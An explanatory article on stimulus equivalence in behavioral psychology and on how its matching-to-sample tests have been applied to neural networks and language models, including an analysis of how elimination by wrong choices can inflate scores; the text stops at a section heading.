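# Stimulus equivalence tests of how language models generalize learned relations

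## Matching-to-sample and the idea of stimulus equivalence

Stimulus equivalence is a finding from behavioral psychology that people who learn a few arbitrary pairings also get related pairings right without being taught them. A person who learns "given A, choose B" and "given B, choose C" can then match B with A, A with C, and C with A. The American psychologist Murray Sidman came across the effect while teaching a boy to read, reported it in 1971, and formally defined it with William Tailby in 1982. Behavior analysts, psychologists who explain behavior by the circumstances and consequences that shaped it, have run experiments on it ever since.

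The tests they developed are relevant to training language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A developer who trains a model on new facts wants to know what else it will now get right or wrong. Suppose the model is taught that a certain brand name belongs to a certain drug, and that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. To find out whether the model will warn a user who asks about drinking while taking the brand-name drug, the developer has to test more than the two taught facts. A score on untaught pairings might answer the question, provided it predicts how the model uses what it was taught when it isn't being tested.

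### One trial, then a whole experiment

Most of this research uses matching-to-sample, a procedure in which the learner sees one sample stimulus and chooses among several comparison stimuli. (A stimulus is anything the learner can perceive and respond to, such as a word, picture or sound.) Barnes, Hegarty and Smeets (1997) used a version of it in *Relating Equivalence Relations to Equivalence Relations*. A nonsense syllable, say ZID, appears in the middle of a computer screen. The participant presses a key, the syllable vanishes, and 0.4 seconds later four others appear, one in each corner, for the participant to choose from. During training, the right choice brings up the word "CORRECT" and a beep, and any other choice brings up "WRONG". The right answer moves from corner to corner across trials, so favoring one position doesn't help. The experimenters chose ZID's correct match at random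 for each participant, and the two syllables don't look or sound alike, so participants can learn the match only from the feedback.

The experiment used twelve syllables in four groups of three. Researchers label such stimuli A1, B1, C1, A2 and so on, where the number marks the group and the letter marks the role within it. Participants never see the labels. Half of the participants in the first experiment learned to choose the right B for each A until they made eight correct choices in a row. They then did a mix of A-to-B and A-to-C trials until they made twelve correct choices in a row. The other half started with the C syllables. A threshold of this kind is called a mastery criterion, and a pairing that the experimenter trains directly is called a baseline relation.

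Participants then took a 40-trial test without feedback. They saw B syllables as samples with C syllables to choose from, and the reverse, which had never come up in training. There were eight such pairings, tested five times each, and Barnes and colleagues counted a pass only if a participant got at least four of the five trials right for every pairing. A person guessing among four choices would manage that for a single pairing one time in 64, and for all eight about once in 280 trillion attempts. Participants who failed went back to training and took the test again. A pairing that a learner gets right without being trained on it, because it follows from trained ones, is a derived relation.

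The test has to run without feedback because feedback would teach the pairings being tested. The mastery criterion matters when a learner fails. Someone who gets A to B right 70 percent of the time and B to C right 70 percent of the time will get both right only about half the time, so a poor score on A to C may only mean that the trained pairings were poorly learned. *Equivalence Class Formation in Adults with Severe Behavioral Problems* criticizes an earlier experiment on similar grounds. Half of the eight participants, all inpatients with schizophrenia, passed the test, but the experimenters had accepted 70 percent correct as mastery.

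A learner can get a high training score either by choosing the comparison that goes with the sample (select control) or by ruling out the others (reject control), and we can't tell from the score alone which it did.

### Sidman's reading lesson

*O primeiro experimento* (Sidman, 2009) is a Portuguese edition of the 1971 report that began this line of research, with a commentary Sidman wrote later. His pupil, Kent, was a 17-year-old with severe intellectual disabilities who lived in an institution. Kent could pick out the picture of a cat when he heard "cat", and he could name pictures aloud, but he could not read. He could tell printed words apart, since he matched them to identical printed words 95 percent of the time, but he did not connect them with anything else he knew.

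Sidman taught Kent one new skill, which was to hear a word and choose the matching printed word from eight. He used 20 three-letter words. *What Sidman Did* (Critchfield, Barnes-Holmes and Dougher, 2018) reproduces his recollection that the teaching took more than 15 hours over four weeks. Kent reached 100 percent on one set of slides but did badly on a second set, which had the same words in different positions and with different wrong choices. Apparently he had learned the slides, a problem familiar to people who train neural networks. Sidman spent some of the teaching time on this problem. He kept changing the wrong choices, and Kent's score on a set he had not seen for a month rose from 20 percent to 80 percent.

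In the tests that followed, Kent matched pictures to printed words and printed words to pictures, getting nearly all of the 40 pairings right. He also read the words aloud. He had been taught none of this, and Sidman had not expected it. Sidman had designed the experiment to test the neurologist Norman Geschwind's theory that people usually come to understand a written word through its sound. He thought the theory was naive and wanted to show that it was.

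The journal *Science* rejected the paper. Its reviewer suspected that Kent had just become better at matching tasks in general, and wanted a comparison with words he had not been taught. Sidman replied that each printed word or picture appeared as a sample only once in each test, so Kent could not have learned the matches gradually. That seems right, and it is more important than Sidman acknowledges, because Kent was still earning candy and pennies for correct choices during those tests. (Sidman later switched to unrewarded tests.) General practice at matching also can't teach anyone which printed word goes with a picture of a cat.

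One weakness is that the result depended heavily on a single pupil, Kent. Some later learners needed several rounds of testing before the new pairings appeared, and Sidman admits that he would probably have reported a negative result and moved on if Kent had been one of them. Critchfield and colleagues recount that other researchers hardly cited the report for years before it came to be seen as a landmark.

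### Three properties and a count

When Sidman first wrote of "equivalence" he had no technical meaning in mind. The definition came with the 1982 paper, which Sidman and Tailby (2006), in *Discriminação condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo*, republished in translation. Its starting point is that good performance in training establishes only a conditional rule, "if A1, then B1". Such a rule may run one way. To find out whether the learner treats A1 and B1 as equivalent, an experimenter needs further tests, and Sidman and Tailby took them from the definition of an equivalence relation in elementary mathematics:

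- Reflexivity is matching each stimulus to itself without training (A to A).
- Symmetry is matching B to A after training only A to B.
- Transitivity is matching A to C after training only A to B and B to C.

Stimulus equivalence is the outcome in which trained pairings yield all three, so that the stimuli form one class.

An experimenter can show reflexivity only if a child matches stimuli to themselves without being rewarded for it. Teaching the child to match red to red and green to green doesn't establish reflexivity, because the child might be matching "red" to "bright" and "green" to "dark".

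In the smallest interesting case the class has three members. Three stimuli make nine ordered pairs, counting each stimulus paired with itself. Training covers two of them, AB and BC. Seven remain:

- AA, BB and CC, by reflexivity
- BA and CB, by symmetry
- AC, by transitivity
- CA, which needs symmetry and transitivity together

Because CA requires both symmetry and transitivity, experimenters often test it alone instead of running the whole set of tests. Athabasca University's teaching page *Concept Definition* illustrates the drawback with a child, Lois, who learns to choose a picture when she hears a word, and then to choose a printed word when she sees the picture. In the CA test, she sees the printed word and chooses among three spoken ones. If she is right every time, she has shown both properties, but if she is right only a third of the time, she is guessing, and her score doesn't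 show which property is missing.

In general, a class of n stimuli has n² ordered pairs. Linking them all takes n − 1 trained pairings, since each new member needs one tie to the existing group. That leaves

n² − (n − 1)

derived relations: 7 for three stimuli, 13 for four, 91 for ten. Leaving out the pairs of a stimulus with itself, the count is (n − 1)², or 4, 9 and 81. The taught part grows in step with the class and the derived part with its square, which is why teachers took an interest. The formula applies to each class separately, so when Plazas (2025), in *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?*, counts 14 derived relations from four trained ones, that is two classes with seven each.

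Sidman and Tailby tried the larger case with eight children between five and seven years old. The stimuli were Greek letters and their spoken names, which the children were unlikely to know. Each child learned to choose the matching letters from sets B and C when they heard a name (set A), and then to choose the matching C letter when they saw a letter from a fourth set, D. With three items in each set, this made nine baseline relations in three classes of four. The final criterion was 44 correct out of 45. Before testing, the experimenters gradually reduced the rewards until only about one correct answer in five earned a penny, so that a test trial without a penny would not be unusual. They then mixed the test trials with baseline trials.

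Six of the eight children immediately matched B letters to D letters, and D to B, although they had never been taught to match those two sets. Leaving aside identity matching, the experiment tested 18 pairings derived from the nine trained ones, while the formula gives 27. The other nine go from a printed letter to a spoken name, and testing them would have required presenting three spoken names at once as choices, which nobody could have understood.

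The training arrangement determines which property each test isolates. Two pairings can connect three stimuli in three ways. In a linear series, the comparison of the first pairing becomes the sample of the second, as in Lois's lessons. In one-to-many training, one sample goes with several comparisons. Schedlowski, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Matching and Stimulus Equivalence Learning Paradigms for Memory Rehabilitation*, give the example of a patient who learns to match the name "Anna" to a photograph and also to the word "daughter". In many-to-one training, several samples go with one comparison. *Exploring the Potential of Matching‐to‐Sample‐Based Training Protocols to Enhance Language Abilities* gives the example of matching both the spoken and the printed word "dog" to one drawing.

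| Training structure | Trained | Symmetry alone | Transitivity alone | Symmetry and transitivity together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear series | AB, BC | BA, CB | AC | CA |
| One-to-many | AB, AC | BA, CA | none | BC, CB |
| Many-to-one | AB, CB | BA, BC | none | AC, CA |

Only the linear series allows a test of transitivity without symmetry. Kent's training was one-to-many, with the spoken word as the shared sample, so his success with pictures and print depended on both properties. Authors often use the term "transitivity" loosely. Schedlowski and colleagues apply it to the step from Anna's photograph to "daughter", though that step also requires going from the photograph back to "Anna", the reverse of what the patient learned. The distinction matters for a learner that can chain pairings but can't reverse them, because it would pass the AC test after linear training and fail every test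 in the last column.

People derive other relations besides sameness, and relational frame theory, an account of language and thought that grew out of this research, has broader terms that cover them. Barnes-Holmes, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *Relational Frame Theory and Stimulus Equivalence*, define mutual entailment as the general form of symmetry, in which a relation from A to B fixes a relation from B to A, though not always the same one. If A is better than B, then B is worse than A. Combinatorial entailment is the general form of transitivity, in which two relations combine to fix a third. For example, A and C are the same if each of them is the opposite of B. The third term, transformation of function, is a change in how a learner responds to one stimulus because it is related to another whose function the learner has already been trained in. After a bad experience with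 a dog, a person may flinch at the word "dog". Not every response transfers, since people don't try to pat the word. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science therefore separates contextual cues that govern which relation applies from those that govern which functions change.

### Why people pass

Adults and typically developing children pass these tests reliably. Young children with little language generally don't, and neither do other animals without extensive special training. Plazas cites longitudinal studies in which infants began to derive relations only after they had some language. Equivalence and language are therefore correlated, but behavior analysts disagree about why.

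Sidman argued that reinforcement, the reward that follows a correct choice, produces equivalence classes directly. He considered this a basic fact about learning, like reinforcement itself, that needed no further explanation. The account is simple, but reward also shapes the behavior of pigeons and monkeys, so it needs to explain why they don't pass equivalence tests as people do.

Relational frame theory treats deriving as a learned skill. In Barnes-Holmes and colleagues' account, a small child is rewarded for going from word to object and from object to word, with many words and objects. From a single pair, the child might learn only about that pair. Over many pairs, the particular shapes and sounds stop mattering and only the act of reversing stays constant, so the child eventually reverses a new pair on first meeting it. This account easily explains the link between deriving and language,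 because learning to talk and learning to derive are largely the same training, and neither causes the other.

Horne and Lowe (1996), in *On the origins of naming and other symbolic behavior*, explain equivalence through naming. A child who acquires a name learns to respond to it as a listener and to say it as a speaker, so the name works in both directions from the start. Things that the child names alike, or whose names the child links, then form a class. On this view, equivalence results from several kinds of naming and is not a single phenomenon. Sidman and Tailby had earlier asked the children in their study to name the letters after the matching tests, and concluded that giving every member of a class the same name was neither necessary nor sufficient for equivalence. That counts against the simplest version of the naming account but doesn't rule out Horne and Lowe's, which allows for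 kinds of naming other than a shared label. Silent naming is also hard to rule out in anyone who can talk.

The learned-skill account has the clearest implication for language models. A model's training text contains an enormous number of relations, many stated in both directions. If reversing and combining relations are skills learned from varied examples, a model could learn them too, so the question is whether its training supplies the right kind of examples. The other two accounts are harder to apply to models because they rest on reinforcement or on a child's experience as a speaker and listener.

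Sidman also made the larger claim that words get their meaning by being equivalent to the things they refer to. Plazas rejects this, arguing that reference is not reflexive, symmetrical or transitive. It isn't symmetrical, for example, because the word "dog" refers to dogs but a dog doesn't refer to the word. If Plazas is right, passing every equivalence test would be no evidence that a learner grasps what words refer to. The tests would still measure which untaught pairings follow from taught ones, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

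### Premises in the prompt, premises in the weights

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. It does this using its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, most of which make the token that came next in some training text slightly more probable. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, and reading it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less text, and does change them.

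An experimenter can therefore supply the same premises in the prompt or through training. In an in-context test, the experimenter states in the prompt that ZID goes with CUG and CUG goes with VEK, then asks which of four syllables goes with ZID. In an in-weights test, the experimenter fine-tunes the model on the two pairings, checks that it reproduces them, and then asks the same question without the premises in the prompt.

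A model can perform differently on relations given in the prompt and relations learned through fine-tuning, for a reason that has little to do with general reasoning ability. When the sentence "ZID goes with CUG" is in the prompt, the model can use it to answer a question that starts from either syllable. After fine-tuning, the sentence is no longer in the prompt. Training has adjusted the weights to make CUG more probable after ZID, but only an experiment can show whether the same adjustment also makes ZID more probable after CUG. A good score on one kind of test therefore doesn't establish how the model would score on the other.

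Kent's situation was closer to the in-weights test, because his lessons were over and nothing on the panel showed him which printed word went with which sound. Sidman and Tailby's children had a slightly easier test, because baseline trials were mixed in with the test trials and served as reminders.

Evaluators can use both tests of relations given in context and tests of relations learned in training. A company that puts its refund policy in the prompt needs to know what the model will conclude from that text. A developer who fine-tunes a model on corrected medical facts needs to know whether the model applies the corrections to questions that were not in the training data, and an in-context score could be badly misleading about that.

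Critchfield and colleagues contrast mapping the relations a person already has, as cognitive scientists did with networks of associated words, with building new ones from scratch. Many tests of language models map existing relations by asking about real facts. But a model trained on much of the public internet has probably met any well-known pair in both orders, so a correct answer to a reversed question may be recall. Invented syllables avoid this problem for the same reason that Greek letters suited five-year-olds. Kent's trouble with the slides also applies to language models, so a model that chooses correctly against one fixed set of wrong answers should be tested again with others.

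In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) described Sidman's reading study and recommended relational frame theory as a source of experiments that isolate how neural networks reason about relations. They found the theory "surprisingly absent from the machine learning literature" and attributed its absence partly to behaviorism's unpopularity and partly to disputes over whether the theory is clear or new. Drawing on the theory, they also suggested that repeated exposure to one relation with many different pairs of objects might help a network learn the relation itself. They concluded more broadly that neural networks fall well short of human generalization, but this conclusion predates today's language models and needs checking against them. Their recommendation does not depend on that conclusion, since the same experiments can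 show where a capable model derives relations and where it fails to.

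## Learned association or derived relation: networks trained on matching trials

Researchers have run equivalence tests on artificial neural networks since 1993, and some networks have passed. It is harder to show that those networks derived a relation, because a learner can often get an untrained pairing right just from what it has learned about the wrong answers.

### Choosing by elimination

A learner that sees A1 and picks B1 over B2 may be selecting B1 (select control) or rejecting B2 (reject control). *This or not that* (Wolff, Galizio and Bruce, 2024) defines reject control as control in which the correct comparison plays no part until the learner responds, so the learner may know nothing about B1.

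People also choose by exclusion. When they see a cup, a ball and an unfamiliar gadget and hear a word they don't know, they usually pick the gadget. *Learning by exclusion in individuals with autism and Down syndrome* describes the effect as widely replicable, but notes that an early study found no stable learning of the new pairings afterwards. People can evidently choose the right object without having learned to pair it with the word.

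A blank-comparison test separates select control from reject control by replacing one of the comparisons with a neutral stimulus. If the blank replaces the wrong comparison, the learner needs select control to find the right one. If the blank replaces the right comparison, the learner needs reject control to avoid the wrong one and choose the blank. Wolff and colleagues trained four rats on this procedure using cups with scented lids, then added blanks to a memory task in which the rats had to pick whichever smell was new that session. The rats were accurate when they had to select and above chance when they had to reject, so they had been using both kinds of control.

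Behavior analysts disagree about whether reject control hurts or helps equivalence. In 1992 Carrigan and Sidman predicted that it would produce errors on some equivalence tests but not others. Suppose a learner has learned only that A1 rules out B2 and that B2 rules out C1. A1 is then linked to C1, through B2, as something to avoid, so the learner wrongly picks C2 on an A-to-C test. By the same logic, it avoids matching A1 to itself. But it passes the symmetry test, because B2 rules out A1 and leaves A2.

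The evidence from people since then is mixed. *Comparing delayed matching to sample with three variations of the training-IRAP* (Silvestre, Harte and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which participants did better after learning both what to choose and what to avoid. Its own experiment with 68 students fits this pattern. Students who judged each pair separately as "same" or "different" formed classes more often than those who did matching-to-sample, at least after the experimenters removed time pressure and a few other features from the judging task.

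### Seventy-two simulations

In *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*, Carrillo and Betancort (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained two designs on matching trials: BERT, in which every position in a sequence can draw on every other, and GPT, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. Both learned the baseline relations in all twelve simulations, but they passed the tests only after linear-series training that included real wrong choices to reject. Carrillo and Betancort suspected that the networks were choosing answers by rejecting the wrong ones.

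Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, put that suspicion to the test. They used four classes of six stimuli, A1 to F1, A2 to F2 and so on, each an arbitrary token. A trial consisted of a sample and three comparisons. A learner had to get 90 percent of baseline trials right before testing, and every one reached at least 99 percent. There were 18 kinds of training, which came from combining three choices:

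- The training structure was a linear series (AB, BC, CD, DE, EF), one-to-many with A as the shared sample, or many-to-one with A as the shared comparison.
- The wrong comparisons were either standard or "biased". In standard training, the wrong choices for A1 and B1 are other B stimuli, as in most experiments with people. In biased training, they can be any of the 18 stimuli in the other three classes.
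- The learner could pick up both kinds of relation, only select relations, or only reject relations. To remove one kind, the experimenters replaced the wrong or the right comparisons with dummy stimuli.

Everyone took the same tests, with standard wrong choices and no feedback. Passing a test required 90 percent correct, and guessing would give 33 percent.

Four learners each went through every kind of training once, for a total of 72 runs. Three were networks, namely BERT, GPT, and a simpler feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output through a single layer of 50,000 units. The fourth was a lookup table, which Carrillo and colleagues included as a benchmark for pure association. It holds one number for every combination of sample and comparison. Each number starts at 0.5, plus a tiny random amount to break ties, and becomes 1 if choosing that comparison earns a reward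 or 0 if the comparison is wrong. At test, the table picks the comparison with the highest number. It can't reverse or combine what it has learned, so there is no evidence that a network derives relations if it scores no better than the table.

Only six of the 72 runs passed any test. All six had biased wrong choices, and three of the six were the lookup table. The best results came from biased linear-series training with both kinds of relation:

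| Learner | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Feedforward network | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Lookup table | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Only the BERT run passed all three tests, though two others came close. Without the lookup table for comparison, the BERT result would look like a clear case of stimulus equivalence. With standard wrong choices, no learner scored above 0.62 after linear-series training.

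### Why a lookup table does so well

In one symmetry trial from the biased linear-series condition, B1 is the sample and A1, A2 and A3 are the choices. When B1 was the sample in training, C1 was the correct choice, and each of the 18 stimuli from classes 2, 3 and 4 was a wrong choice on some trial. The lookup table's row for B1 therefore has a 1 for C1 and a 0 for those 18 stimuli, including A2 and A3. A1 was never a choice when B1 was the sample, so its value is still about 0.5, and the table picks A1 because 0.5 is higher than 0. It would pick A1 even without the training that paired A1 with B1, because that training changes only the row for A1.

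This works for every sample from A to E. It fails for the F stimuli, which come last in the series and are never samples in training. All the numbers in their rows stay near 0.5, so the random additions decide, and the lookup table is right about a third of the time. There are six reflexivity pairs, five symmetry pairs and 20 others, which Carrillo and colleagues count as transitivity. F is the sample in one, one and four of them. The expected scores are therefore:

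- reflexivity: (5 + 1/3) / 6 = 0.89
- symmetry: (4 + 1/3) / 5 = 0.87
- transitivity: (16 + 4/3) / 20 = 0.87

The 20 transitivity pairs must include backward ones such as C to A, which also require symmetry. If the test had covered only forward pairs such as A to C, F would never have been the sample and the lookup table would have scored 1.00, but it scored 0.86.

Two of the three reported scores are almost exactly as expected, but symmetry is 0.95 instead of 0.87, which looks like luck. The lookup table draws its random additions once, at the start, so it always makes the same choice for the same sample and comparisons. In the symmetry test, it has to guess on only four samples, F1 to F4. If the random additions break the ties correctly for three of them and incorrectly for the fourth, the score is (4 + 0.75) / 5, which is 0.95. If the test uses all the combinations of wrong choices equally,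 about one run in twenty would score at least that high. In the reject-only version of the same training, where the expected score is the same, the lookup table scored 0.88.

The same reasoning predicts the scores for the other two structures. In many-to-one training, every stimulus except A serves as a sample, while in one-to-many training only A does. The scores reported below come from biased training with both kinds of relation.

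| Structure and test | Expected by elimination | Lookup table | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear series, reflexivity | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear series, symmetry | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Linear series, transitivity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Many-to-one, reflexivity | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Many-to-one, symmetry | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Many-to-one, transitivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
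| One-to-many, reflexivity | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| One-to-many, symmetry | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| One-to-many, transitivity | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The many-to-one rows are the most informative because, after this training, a learner can derive an answer such as B to C only by reversing a trained pair. The lookup table gets all of these trials right but scores at chance on reversal itself, and the feedforward network does nearly the same. The transitivity score alone would therefore make both appear to have mastered the hardest test.

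After one-to-many training, learners can gain almost nothing by eliminating wrong choices, and none reached 70 percent on any test. People do about as well with this structure as with many-to-one training. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to use biased wrong choices, which yield many more training trials, should use one-to-many training because elimination would be a less likely explanation for a high score.

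Elimination doesn't explain the human results described earlier. The children in Sidman and Tailby's study chose among letters from a single set, as in standard training. When they then matched D letters to B letters, a lookup table would have had only values that training had not changed, so it would have chosen at random.

### Where the networks part from the lookup table

The feedforward network's scores after linear-series training exactly match what elimination predicts, and its input code makes that nearly inevitable. The code gives each stimulus one input unit for the sample position and a separate unit for each comparison position, so the network has no information that A1 as a sample and A1 as a comparison are the same stimulus. The units for F stimuli in the sample position are never active during training. Their connections keep their random starting values, and the network can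 only perform at chance when an F stimulus is the sample. A child who learns to match letters can at least see that a letter is the same in either position. This network's failure on reflexivity and symmetry is therefore little evidence about whether feedforward networks can derive relations.

Transformers don't have this handicap, because they use the same internal code for a token wherever it appears and add a separate code for its position. That may be why BERT did better than elimination alone would allow. Even if it made no mistakes with samples A to E, it must have been right on roughly 94 percent of the reflexivity trials with F samples, 85 percent of the symmetry trials and 75 percent of the transitivity trials to reach its totals. Carrillo and colleagues describe the networks' performance as comparable to the lookup table's, which understates BERT's result.

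How BERT solved the tests instead can only be guessed. In training, F1 was a wrong choice when A2 was the sample. A network that treats the pair alike in either order could use this to rule out A2 when F1 is the sample, which would be a kind of symmetry between stimuli that don't go together. But that wouldn't help it match F1 to F1, since no F stimulus was ever a wrong choice for another F. BERT may have learned something closer to class membership. If so, the biased training had already given it most of that information, because for five members of each class it showed BERT every stimulus outside the class. The result also comes from a single run, and BERT scored 0.56 or less on every test in every other condition.

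GPT's results with standard wrong choices are stranger. The lookup table has nothing to go on there, yet GPT scored well above chance on symmetry and close to zero on reflexivity:

| Structure (standard wrong choices) | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear series | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| One-to-many | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Many-to-one | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Carrillo and colleagues class these scores as low apart from symmetry. But guessing would score 0.33, so 0.04 needs explaining as much as 0.82 does. The scores fit the pattern that Carrigan and Sidman predicted for reject control: reversed answers on reflexivity, correct answers on symmetry, and reversed answers on transitivity whenever an odd number of stimuli lies between the two being tested. In one-to-many and many-to-one training, that number is always one. In the linear series, it is odd for 12 of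 the 20 pairs and even for eight, so right and wrong answers would partly cancel out, and GPT's score there is 0.33, the same as guessing. On this reading, GPT had learned something about the classes but applied it in reverse, as if trained partners were opposites.

Another possible explanation is that GPT sometimes chose none of the three options. The scoring takes the first token GPT produces as its choice, so a token that names none of the options presumably counts as an error. Carrillo and Betancort had reported such "hallucinations" in the earlier study and linked them to training without reject relations. After linear-series training with select relations only, GPT scored between 0.03 and 0.15 on every test, including symmetry, which looks more like invalid answers than reversed ones. A tally of GPT's raw answers would show which explanation holds for the standard conditions.

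All the networks did badly in the select-only and reject-only conditions, possibly because they could get every training trial right without using the sample. Carrillo and colleagues instead take the select-only failures to show how much the networks depend on reject relations. But in select-only training every wrong choice is a dummy, so a network can choose whatever isn't a dummy, and in reject-only training it can always choose the dummy. Neither rule helps on a test without dummies. These shortcuts would also explain the largest gap between the networks and the benchmark. After biased reject-only training with a linear series, the lookup table scored 0.85, 0.88 and 0.85, while all three networks stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The lookup table has to store its numbers by sample, whereas the networks could ignore the sample.

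So these conditions don't show what a network would do with select relations alone. The main finding doesn't depend on them. In this design, biased wrong choices can allow a learner that cannot derive relations to score 0.95 on symmetry and 1.00 on transitivity. Whether the networks derived anything is less certain than Carrillo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They acknowledge that they ran each condition once, did not tune the transformers for the task and did not examine what the networks had stored.

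### Earlier simulations and the symmetry they couldn't test

Many older simulations had the reverse problem with their input codes. Vernucio and Debert (2016) describe theirs in full in *Computational Simulation of Equivalence Class Formation Using the go/no-go Procedure*. Their network had nine input units, one for each stimulus, set to 1 if the stimulus was present and 0 if it wasn't. A1 had the first unit and B1 the eighth, so the pair was coded as 100000010 whether A1 or B1 came first. A symmetry trial therefore had the same input as the training trial, and any network that had learned the baseline relation would pass. Vernucio and Debert recognized this and left symmetry out of their tests.

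RELNET, the first model in this line, was published by Barnes and Hampson in 1993. It had additional input units that marked which stimulus was the sample rather than a comparison. According to critics cited by Vernucio and Debert, those units behaved the same way in training and at test and could determine the answer by themselves.

Vernucio and Debert replaced matching-to-sample with a go/no-go task to avoid marking a sample. Their network received two stimuli at a time and had to respond "go" if they belonged together and "no-go" if they didn't. It learned AB and BC for two classes and was then tested on A and C together for the first time. It also learned all three pairs of an additional class, X, Y and Z, as a stand-in for what people know about relations before an experiment. Four of six runs passed with the additional class, and two of six passed without it. Vernucio and Debert's conclusion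 that such training is essential is too strong, since two runs passed without it and a difference of two runs out of six could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, three of the four networks that failed got the test backwards, responding "go" to stimuli from different classes and "no-go" to stimuli from the same class. Vernucio and Debert cite an explanation from Tovar and Torres, who had seen the same reversal in 2012. The network learns "go" for A1 with B1 and for B1 with C1, which favors "go" for A1 with C1. But it also learns "no-go" for A1 with B2 and for B2 with C1, which favors "no-go" for the same pair. The baseline training is consistent with both answers. People seem to start with a preference for "go" here, but nothing gives a network with random weights the same preference. GPT's scores suggest the same kind of reversal.

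Some models don't make choices. Tovar and Westermann (2017), in *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes*, simulated three published experiments, including Sidman and Tailby's, and read the results from the strength of the connections between the units for each stimulus. They justified this with evidence that people respond faster and more accurately to stimuli that are more strongly related. This is a reasonable way to model people's speed and accuracy, but a strong connection between A and C is an association, and the method can't distinguish an association from a derived relation.

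### Systems with derivation built in

Other researchers instead build a system that can derive relations. In *Equivalence Projective Simulation as a Framework for Modeling Formation of Stimulus Equivalence*, Mofrad, Yazidi and colleagues (2020) modified projective simulation, a method for building artificial agents that learn from reward, so that equivalence relations would emerge. In a later version of the model, described in *Elucidating simulated equivalence responding through dynamic visualization of structural connectivity*, the agent's memory is a network of the observations and actions it has encountered. Carrillo and colleagues, who include Mofrad and Yazidi, credit the 2020 model with reproducing prominent experiments on people. The model is useful for studying how a change in training might affect a learner that forms classes, but it can't show whether a learner without the modification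 would form them.

The psychologist Robert Johansson works with NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that reasons with explicit statements. One of its basic operations is chaining statements, so from "Tweety is a bird" and "birds are animals" it concludes that Tweety is an animal. It also records how often each statement has held and how much evidence supports it. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (Johansson, 2025) proposes adding "acquired relations" to NARS. When NARS earns a reward for choosing B1 given A1, it would also store a statement that relates A1 to B1, which it could use in further reasoning. Johansson worked through the derivations on paper and did not run them.

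In *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*, Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse (2025) tested whether NARS could derive relations it had not been trained on. Each trial showed a cue, SAME or OPPOSITE, along with a sample and two comparisons. In the first phase, they taught NARS to reverse and combine relations by rewarding it for relating X to Y and Y to X, then Y to Z and X to Z. In the second phase, they trained A to B and A to C with new stimuli. They then tested B to C without feedback, and NARS was right on every trial, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. On some of these trials, it had to infer that two stimuli were the same because both were the opposite of a third.

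The lookup table would fail this test because B was never a sample in the second phase, so NARS did derive the answers. It is less clear how much of this skill NARS learned. The experimenters rewarded reversal and combination directly, though with other stimuli, and NARS has a built-in ability to replace particular stimuli in a rule with variables. Once it has a rule such as "if X is the same as Y and Y is the opposite of Z, then X is the opposite of Z", it can apply the rule to any stimuli. A neural network has no such built-in ability and would have to learn an equivalent.

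The first phase resembles what relational frame theory says happens in childhood, when a learner is rewarded for many pairs in both directions. By contrast, Carrillo and colleagues' networks started from random weights, saw only arbitrary tokens, and never saw any baseline pair in both orders, so the theory would predict that they fail. Their transformers were also tiny (roughly ten million weights, estimated from their dimensions), so their failures are weak evidence about what a pretrained language model can derive.

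## Combinatorial entailment when the premises are in the prompt

Unlike the small networks in the simulations above, a pretrained language model has been trained on text that describes many relations. The easiest way to test what it learned from that text is to state a few premises in the prompt, name the relations in words, and ask what follows. Behavior analysts already had such a test for people, and in 2025 three psychologists at Ghent University ran a much larger version on four language models.

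### What two relations fix

In combinatorial entailment, the relations of A to B and B to C together fix the relation of A to C, though not every combination does so. Transitivity, where all three relations are the same, is the rule for sameness, as Greff and colleagues note, but other relations combine by other rules. A derivation table lists them:

| A to B | B to C | A to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
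| same | same | same | same |
| same | opposite | opposite | opposite |
| opposite | opposite | same | same |
| same | different | different | different |
| different | different | nothing follows | nothing follows |
| more | more | more | less |
| more | less | nothing follows | nothing follows |

The last column reverses the relations in the column before it by mutual entailment. Only the same-same and more-more rows show transitivity. Two differences don't determine a third relation, because if ZID differs from CUG and CUG differs from VEK, ZID and VEK may be the same or different. The opposite-opposite row assumes that each thing has exactly one opposite.

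Longer chains need several steps. Suppose the premises are that JOM is the opposite of PIB, PIB is the opposite of KEV, and KEV is the opposite of DUL, and the question is whether DUL is the same as JOM. The first two premises make JOM the same as KEV. KEV is the opposite of DUL, so JOM is too. Reversing that relation makes DUL the opposite of JOM, so the answer is no.

A quicker way is to count the opposites. An odd number gives "opposite" and an even number gives "same", but anyone who overlooks one premise gets the wrong answer. Missing a premise matters less in a chain of "more than". If JOM is more than PIB, PIB more than KEV and KEV more than DUL, someone who loses track of the middle premise will still probably say that JOM is more than DUL. Long chains of opposites should therefore be harder than chains of comparisons with the same number of steps.

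### Thirteen thousand problems

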